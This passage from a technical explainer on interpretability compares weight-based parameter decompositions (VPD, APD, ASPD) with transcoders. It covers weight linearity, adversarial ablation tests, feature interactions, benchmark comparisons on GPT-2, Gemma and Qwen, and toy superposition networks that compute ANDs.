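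Random factors are also a weak test because they leave the average unimportant subcomponent at half strength and, with thousands of subcomponents, practically never remove nearly all of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with random factors only and otherwise identical settings. It did much worse when the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely removed. They report that without the adversarial term, a search can find combinations that do worse than random guessing. A long enough search can also find such combinations for the finished VPD decomposition.

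### How much robustness is too much?

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition and think it is achievable, but they don't want complete robustness. Their reason is superposition, in which many circuits share a layer's neurons and each idle circuit adds a little noise to the result.

Suppose 400 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum is typically around 0.2. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, about 200 positive ones remain and the sum is about 2. To hold up under every possible removal, the explanation for each input would have to count hundreds of circuits as important even though the model hardly uses them there. It would be much longer, and more accurate only for removals that hardly anyone would make by accident.

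To keep the search from exploiting such noise, the evaluation uses the same settings for all 128 texts. Noise should differ from text to text, so removals tuned to one text should do little on the others, whereas a systematic flaw in the decomposition should affect many. (Training uses a cheaper search, which keeps its settings from one batch to the next and improves them by three steps each time. Since the decomposition could learn to trap such a search in a poor solution, the evaluation starts afresh.)

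They think the amount of robustness needed depends on which removals people will want to make. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that are important in texts about biology to erase the model's knowledge of the subject. The edited model should behave normally on other subjects, though failures on a handful of inputs would be tolerable. They concede that idle circuits take some part in the computation, so a description that omits these circuits is mostly but not completely faithful.

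The noise argument explains why some divergence is acceptable, but it is less convincing for a value of 40. That value comes from settings shared by all 128 texts, which were supposed to expose systematic flaws. The search may still fit some noise, because it adjusts tens of thousands of factors to a fairly small sample. Applying the same factors to new texts would help distinguish the two, since damage from fitted noise should mostly disappear there, unlike damage from a systematic flaw.

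### Do the weights of separate mechanisms add up?

So far we have assumed that removing a mechanism means subtracting its weights. Braun and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly when they introduced APD. They contend that if a network uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, a single vector in the space of all the network's weights implements that mechanism, even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Subtracting the vector should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

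Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, has since questioned whether trained networks are like this. He separates two properties that are easy to run together. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. Under mechanistic faithfulness, as he uses the term, there is a setting of the network's weights for every selection of them: all three, any two, any one, or none. Weight linearity adds that these settings sum:

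θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

A network could have the first property without the second. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(w₁a + w₂b − 1), with both weights equal to 1. When a and b are both 1, its output is 1. Suppose we attribute 0.5 of that output to each of two mechanisms, A and B. The weights (1.5, 0) give the output of A alone, and (0, 1.5) give that of B alone, so suitable weights exist for each selection of mechanisms. But these two pairs of weights sum to (1.5, 1.5), which gives an output of 2 instead of 1. If we try to remove B by setting w₂ to 0 in the original weights, the output falls to 0 instead of 0.5.

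Heimersheim's main reason for doubt is that when several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, its response to any of them depends on the others, and removing some shifts the effective threshold for the rest. He thinks a network's weights would have to be quite special for its mechanisms to be separable by subtraction.

His other example contains no nonlinearity. A matrix multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, in a network that represents three features by directions 120 degrees apart. If each feature gets its own rank-one component that multiplies its direction by 5, the three components sum to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5, because each also responds to the other two directions. Shrinking them all by a third corrects the sum, but each component then multiplies its own feature by only 3.33. The other two contribute the remaining 1.67, so none of them is removable.

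APD treats this matrix as a single component, and Heimersheim agrees. The three feature directions sum to zero, so the matrix's effect on two of them determines its effect on the third. No change to the matrix could therefore switch off one feature and leave the other two alone. The example shows that a network can have more features than removable mechanisms. It isn't evidence against weight linearity where separate mechanisms exist, because mechanistic faithfulness already excludes the three-way split here.

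The early toy models provide little evidence either way. Weight linearity holds in the toy model that compresses several features into two dimensions, and in a hand-coded network that approximates curves with straight line segments. But in both, each weight belongs to just one component, so the division is trivial. The model of compressed computation, with 100 functions and 50 neurons, once looked like a harder test, but Heimersheim reports that its creators no longer think it is a real case of computation in superposition.

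The best argument in favour comes from theory. Bushnaq and Jake Mendel have worked out how one network could hold many small circuits in superposition, and in their construction the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights. Each circuit has its own vector in weight space, though circuits still disturb each other slightly because the weights of one respond to the activations of another. In discussions of APD and SPD, a defender of this view reported failing to find any general construction without weight linearity. The same side argues from information theory that the weights can't hold an unlimited surplus of mechanisms, even though activations can represent more features than they have dimensions.

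A limit on the number of mechanisms doesn't imply that their weights add, though, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence about what training produces. Heimersheim found the theoretical constructions encouraging but knew of no trained network shown to work this way. He left the question open and asked for experiments to test it.

VPD's decomposition of a trained language model is the nearest thing to a later answer. At a typical token, the model's predictions change only moderately when thousands of subcomponents are randomly weakened, which would not happen if every removal shifted the thresholds that the important subcomponents rely on. The subcomponents also sum to the weights, but this proves little because a remainder can always make up the difference, as it does in the lookup table. The tolerance to weakening has limits, as the long adversarial searches show. It also concerns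 subcomponents that are unimportant at that token, whereas Heimersheim's worry applies most to mechanisms that share neurons and are in use together.

### The corresponding assumption in transcoders

A transcoder models a layer's output as a sum with one term per latent. Removing a latent subtracts its term and leaves the other latents in that layer unchanged. Latents in the same layer therefore cannot interact in their effect on that layer's output, even if the original neurons do.

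This assumption is much easier to satisfy than weight linearity, because each term may contain a nonlinear function of the input. A latent that computes an AND of two features, such as two digits in an addition problem, adds its output to the sum like any other latent. The sum over latents can therefore be exact even though the effects of the features don't add.

However, removing a latent, which only requires subtracting its term from the layer's output, may cause a change that no edit to the original layer's weights could make. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder had a latent for one repeated datapoint. Removing it would spoil the output at that point and at nearby inputs. In the original layer, each neuron depends on one input, so removing a neuron affects every datapoint where that input has the relevant sign. Heimersheim suspects that mechanistic faithfulness is incompatible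 with transcoders for this kind of reason.

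## What have tests on the same network shown?

Two papers from 2026 apply transcoders and weight decompositions to the same networks. They compare how many pieces each method needs, how well the pieces reproduce the network, and how easy they are to interpret. Neither tests which method is better at recovering interactions between features. Most toy networks with known answers don't test this either, because they compute a separate function of each input.

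### One formula for both

Cao and colleagues write both methods in the same form:

output = Σ_c g_c × (v_c · x) × u_c

Here v_c is the direction that piece c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and g_c is its gate. The methods differ in the gate:

| Method | Gate |
|---|---|
| Transcoder | 1 if v_c · x is positive, otherwise 0 |
| ASPD | 1 if a separate encoder detects feature c in the residual stream, otherwise 0 |
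| VPD | causal importance, from 0 to 1 |

For a transcoder, the gate times the reading is ReLU(v_c · x), ignoring biases. In their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), Cao and colleagues also train the encoder to reconstruct the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder does. This ties each weight component to one feature.

The common formula covers a whole MLP for a transcoder but only one matrix for a weight decomposition. A weight decomposition therefore needs two applications of the formula per MLP, with the neurons' activation function σ between them. The interactions arise in σ, which the formula doesn't contain.

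Cao and colleagues' score for connections inside an MLP also omits σ. It directly compares an up-projection component's write direction, which describes changes to the neurons' inputs, with a down-projection component's read direction, which applies to their outputs. If a component adds 2 to the input of a GELU neuron whose other inputs sum to −5, the neuron's output stays close to zero, but the score counts the full 2.

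### Two ways to deal with interference

Transcoders and weight decompositions also handle interference between overlapping features differently. Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions, with directions 72 degrees apart. Each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 2 is present, with a strength of 1, a piece that reads along feature 1's direction gets 0.31.

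A transcoder latent with a threshold of 0.4 outputs zero here, which removes the interference from the replacement model's computation. A weight subcomponent has no threshold, so it writes 0.31 times its write direction, and the model's own neurons or later layers have to keep the result from affecting the output. If they do, the subcomponent's causal importance can be zero and a circuit diagram can leave it out, even though the interference is still present in the original model's computation.

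A threshold can also turn interference into an interaction. Features 2 and 5 are both neighbours of feature 1, so when both are present, the input to the latent for feature 1 is 0.62. This exceeds the threshold, so a JumpReLU latent outputs 0.62 even though feature 1 is absent. Neither feature has any effect alone, so their mixed difference is 0.62. The weight subcomponent also has a value of 0.62, but each feature adds 0.31 independently, so the mixed difference is zero. Such coincidences should be uncommon if few features are present at once, but in an attribution graph, one would look like a real AND.

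### Tests on single matrices

Cao and colleagues tested four methods on one weight matrix from each of three models: an up-projection in GPT-2 small, a down-projection in Gemma-2-2B and an attention-output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The methods were ASPD, VPD, the transcoder version of the formula, and a variant of VPD with an added loss for reproducing the matrix's own output (the "local loss" in the table). They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens and aimed for an average of 32 active components per token.

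A single matrix is a linear map, so this test has no interactions for any method to find. The transcoders also differ from those in earlier sections, since they use thresholds to imitate a linear map instead of a whole MLP.

The first test measures interpretability. A language model is given four passages on which a component is active and one passage from another component, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The second test measures how precisely one can edit the matrix. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its features, and deleted the weight components that affected this feature most. They then divided the chosen feature's share of the total change in feature activations by the same share for randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

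| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen | Edit ratio: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD did little better than chance on the two larger models. Its components were also highly redundant on Gemma-2-2B, where the sets of tokens that activated two components overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

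Cao and colleagues trained the VPD baselines themselves, and VPD's score on GPT-2 depends on their threshold for counting a component as active. When they ignored causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in their own interpretability test, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, almost the same as the transcoder version's. But on Qwen-3-8B it rose only from 0.22 to 0.26. VPD's training method evidently doesn't transfer easily from a four-layer model to a matrix deep inside a larger one. ASPD also decomposes weights, so VPD's low scores don't show that weight decomposition fails in general.

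The edit ratios make the edits seem more precise than they were. On Qwen-3-8B, only 5.3% of the total change fell on the chosen feature for ASPD, and 2.0% for VPD. The ratios differ by much more than these percentages because deleting random ASPD components had a less focused effect than deleting random VPD components. Some of the side effects probably occur because the model itself has no gates, so deleting a component from the weights removes its contribution on every token, including those where its gate would have been closed.

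ASPD achieves its scores without two of VPD's requirements. Its components don't have to sum to the original matrix, and training doesn't test whether the inactive ones can be removed in any combination. The argument that removable components should interact little therefore doesn't apply to ASPD. When Cao and colleagues added a random-removal test to the transcoder version, its odd-one-out score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. They still think requiring removability may be valuable, because it should produce components that can be edited independently, but they are unsure whether such components can be obtained.

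Cao and colleagues come closest to testing an interaction in their case study of attention. They used ASPD to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, then examined the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One head attends from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". The pair of components that contributes most to this attention score is a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name. Removing both from the weights suppressed the attention pattern.

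This product of a query and a key is an AND across two tokens, but it isn't specific enough to explain which token the head attends to. The word "and" comes after "Mary", which is also a name, so the same product could make the head attend to "and". Cao and colleagues found no component for "token after John" and suggest that a larger decomposition might contain one.

### Transcoders and VPD on the 67-million-parameter model

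Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, each of which approximates one MLP, and with cross-layer transcoders. They used the small language model from their case studies, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the next-token loss increased. A better decomposition should increase the loss less for the same number of active pieces.

The result could depend on what counts as a piece, so they counted in three ways. The simplest count is the number of active latents per transcoder or active subcomponents per matrix. But VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, and a cross-layer latent contributes to several MLPs, so the second count is the number of pieces used to reconstruct one MLP's output. If 10 subcomponents are active in each matrix, VPD uses 20 per MLP. If a cross-layer transcoder has 10 active latents in each of four layers, the last MLP's reconstructed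 output depends on 40 latents.

The third count is the number of weights in the active pieces. A per-layer latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP has one vector of 768 numbers and one of 3,072, or 3,840 in total. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, from one encoder vector and four decoder vectors of 768 numbers each.

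VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder on all three counts. But VPD is trained to match the whole model's output, whereas transcoders are ordinarily trained to match each MLP's output, and the comparison evaluated both by the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained further transcoders to match the model's output, and VPD no longer had a general advantage over them. In this kind of training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's residual stream or one that already contains the errors of transcoders in earlier layers. A third option is to replace only one MLP at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders in the setting they were trained for and in a different one.

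| Training | Same setting | Different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors |
| Stream with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with the original stream |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

In the setting they were trained for, the best transcoders matched or beat VPD. With 16 active latents per layer and the original stream, per-layer transcoders increased the loss by 0.23, while VPD increased it by 0.42. But an accurate copy of each MLP should work about equally well in all three settings, and only VPD came close to doing so.

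Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on a stream with errors learn to compensate for those errors. Some of their latents must then depend on earlier latents' mistakes, a dependency the original model can't contain. However, most circuit studies use transcoders that are each trained to match their own MLP's output, and this training doesn't reward correcting other transcoders' mistakes.

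### Feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the two methods on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. They trained VPD with between half and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they increased transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion.

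VPD's removal requirement explains the difference for the same reason it rules out a lookup table. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies for different contexts, the idle copies would change the output whenever they were switched back on. A transcoder latent that is off contributes nothing, so narrow latents don't interfere with each other in this way.

They also checked whether the additional latents were variants of old ones, by comparing write directions between a small and a large decomposition. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the latents in the small version had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the large version, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. The VPD result is less convincing than the constant number of subcomponents, because VPD's subcomponents may have had few matches at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD twice from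 different random starts, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48. A typical subcomponent could therefore have no match above 0.5.

Transcoders with ordinary training were more consistent from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency between runs matters, since a network might have many equally good decompositions. It matters somewhat for studying interactions, because a list of which subcomponents interact could change from one run to the next.

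### What these scores leave out

Loss, sparsity and interpretability scores don't measure interactions between features. For example, two networks could both have subcomponents A and B, each needed whenever its own feature is present. In the first network, A and B share neurons whose thresholds make the features interact, while in the second they use separate neurons. A perfect decomposition would have the same number of active subcomponents in both networks and add nothing to the loss in either. The passages that activate A and B could also be equally easy to interpret in both.

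The splitting test is also inconclusive. As with the latents for "during", a narrow latent may be a conjunction that the model computes or a fragment of a general feature, and either one adds a latent to the count. VPD's constant count doesn't show that the model has few conjunctions, because the model's neurons can compute them without a separate up-projection subcomponent for each.

Bushnaq and colleagues' measure of shared neurons is closer to what we need. For two up-projection subcomponents c and c′ in the same MLP, it multiplies two overlaps:

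weight overlap = Σ_k |U_kc| |U_kc′| / Σ_k U_kc²

activation overlap = Σ_t |g_c a_c| |g_c′ a_c′| / Σ_t (g_c a_c)²

where k runs over neurons and t over tokens. The first is large if both subcomponents write strongly to the same neurons, and the second if both are important and strongly active on the same tokens. Suppose c writes (1, 1, 0) to three neurons and c′ writes (0, 1, 1). Their weight overlap is 1/2. If c is active on 100 tokens and c′ is active on 20 of these, always with the same strength, the activation overlap is 0.2 and the product is 0.1. A subcomponent compared with itself gets 1.

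In the first layer's MLP, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs either were subcomponents that the clustering step had put in the same component or included one of a few subcomponents that overlapped with almost all the others. The second layer had an especially large number of high scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong.

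A high score shows only that two subcomponents could interact, since the measure leaves out the activation function. Suppose each adds 1 to the same GELU neuron. If the neuron's other inputs sum to −1, the mixed difference is 0.84 − 0 − 0 − 0.16 = 0.68. If they sum to 5, the overlap is the same, but the neuron is in its nearly linear range and the mixed difference is close to 7 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 0. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and note that it also ignores whether an interaction affects the model's output. They report no corresponding measurement for transcoders, so their result doesn't compare the two kinds of circuit.

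### Toy networks with known answers

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which interactions a method should find. Toy networks avoid this problem, but the main ones used to develop parameter decomposition have tasks without interactions. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three such networks, and the SPD paper reused all three.

| Toy network | Task for each output | Interaction in the task |
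|---|---|---|
| Superposition | reproduce its own input through a narrow layer | none |
| Compressed computation | x + ReLU(x) for its own input | none |
| Cross-layer version | a function of its own input, computed over several layers | none |

The toy induction head is an exception, because it has to match features on two different tokens.

The trained networks can still contain interactions that their tasks don't call for. In the superposition toy, five inputs pass through two dimensions and a ReLU produces each output. If the directions are again 72 degrees apart and we ignore the bias, the first output is

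ReLU(x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅)

Input 1 alone gives 1, input 3 alone gives 0, and both together give 0.19. Their mixed difference is 0.19 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.81, although the correct value for the task is zero. This error adds little to the training loss because several inputs are seldom active at once during training.

APD and SPD both found the accepted answer for this toy model, which is one component per input. That answer describes the separate functions correctly but leaves out the unwanted interaction. The results therefore show that the methods can separate functions that share neurons or dimensions, but not how well they would describe an interaction that the network needs for its task.

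### Many ANDs in few neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a task that would make a better test. The network receives m features, of which only a few are present at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a network with one neuron per AND would have to be enormous. They prove that a single MLP layer can represent all the ANDs approximately with a number of neurons that grows only as

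m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors

even if the input features are themselves in superposition. With a thousand times as many features, there are a million times as many pairs, but the layer needs only about a hundred times as many neurons.

A simpler case, in which each feature has its own input, shows how so few neurons can be enough. Take 100,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and connect each neuron to a random tenth of the features. Every connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a ReLU neuron stays off unless at least two of its features are present. For any pair A and B, about 100 neurons are connected to both. The average output of these neurons tells us whether A and B are both present:

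| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 0 |
| A and C | about 0.1 |
| C and D | about 0.01 |

When A and C are present, the error is 0.1 because about a tenth of the neurons shared by A and B also happen to be connected to C. The same 10,000 neurons approximate the AND of each of the 5 billion pairs.

Suppose the rest of the network uses a million of these ANDs and ignores the others. A transcoder reproduces only the layer's output, so it would need a latent for each AND in use. The latent for A and B would compute ReLU(a + b − 1), which gives the exact answer, and its encoder vector would reveal both inputs. The transcoder could instead copy the original 10,000 neurons, but then A and B together would activate about 100 latents instead of one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a million latents. A transcoder with far fewer would have to leave many ANDs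 in its error or approximate them with broader latents.

A weight decomposition could divide the up-projection into 100,000 subcomponents, one per feature. Each would write to the roughly 1,000 neurons connected to its feature, and none would represent an AND. The down-projection could have a subcomponent for each of the million ANDs in use, each averaging about 100 neurons. The active subcomponents would then include one for A, one for B and one for their AND, but the shared neurons would combine A and B.

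In this idealised network, we could still work out the rule from the weights. Features A and B connect to all of the roughly 100 neurons that the down-projection subcomponent reads, while any other feature typically connects to about 10 of them. Finding the AND takes one more step than with a transcoder, but it doesn't require testing every pair of features. The weights in a trained network might be less regular, which would make this step harder.

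The two descriptions also treat the errors differently. When A and C are present, the transcoder latent for "A and B" is exactly zero, but the corresponding down-projection subcomponent has a value of about 0.1. With a million ANDs in use, each feature belongs to 20 of them on average, so about 40 subcomponents would have such small values. VPD should count them as unimportant if their combined effect is small, but an adversarial search could choose removals that make the errors add up.

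No published test appears to have run both methods on a network like this. Braun and colleagues intended the compressed-computation toy model to show that weight components can represent more functions than a layer has neurons. Its creators now doubt that it computes in superposition, and even if it does, each of its functions depends on only one input.
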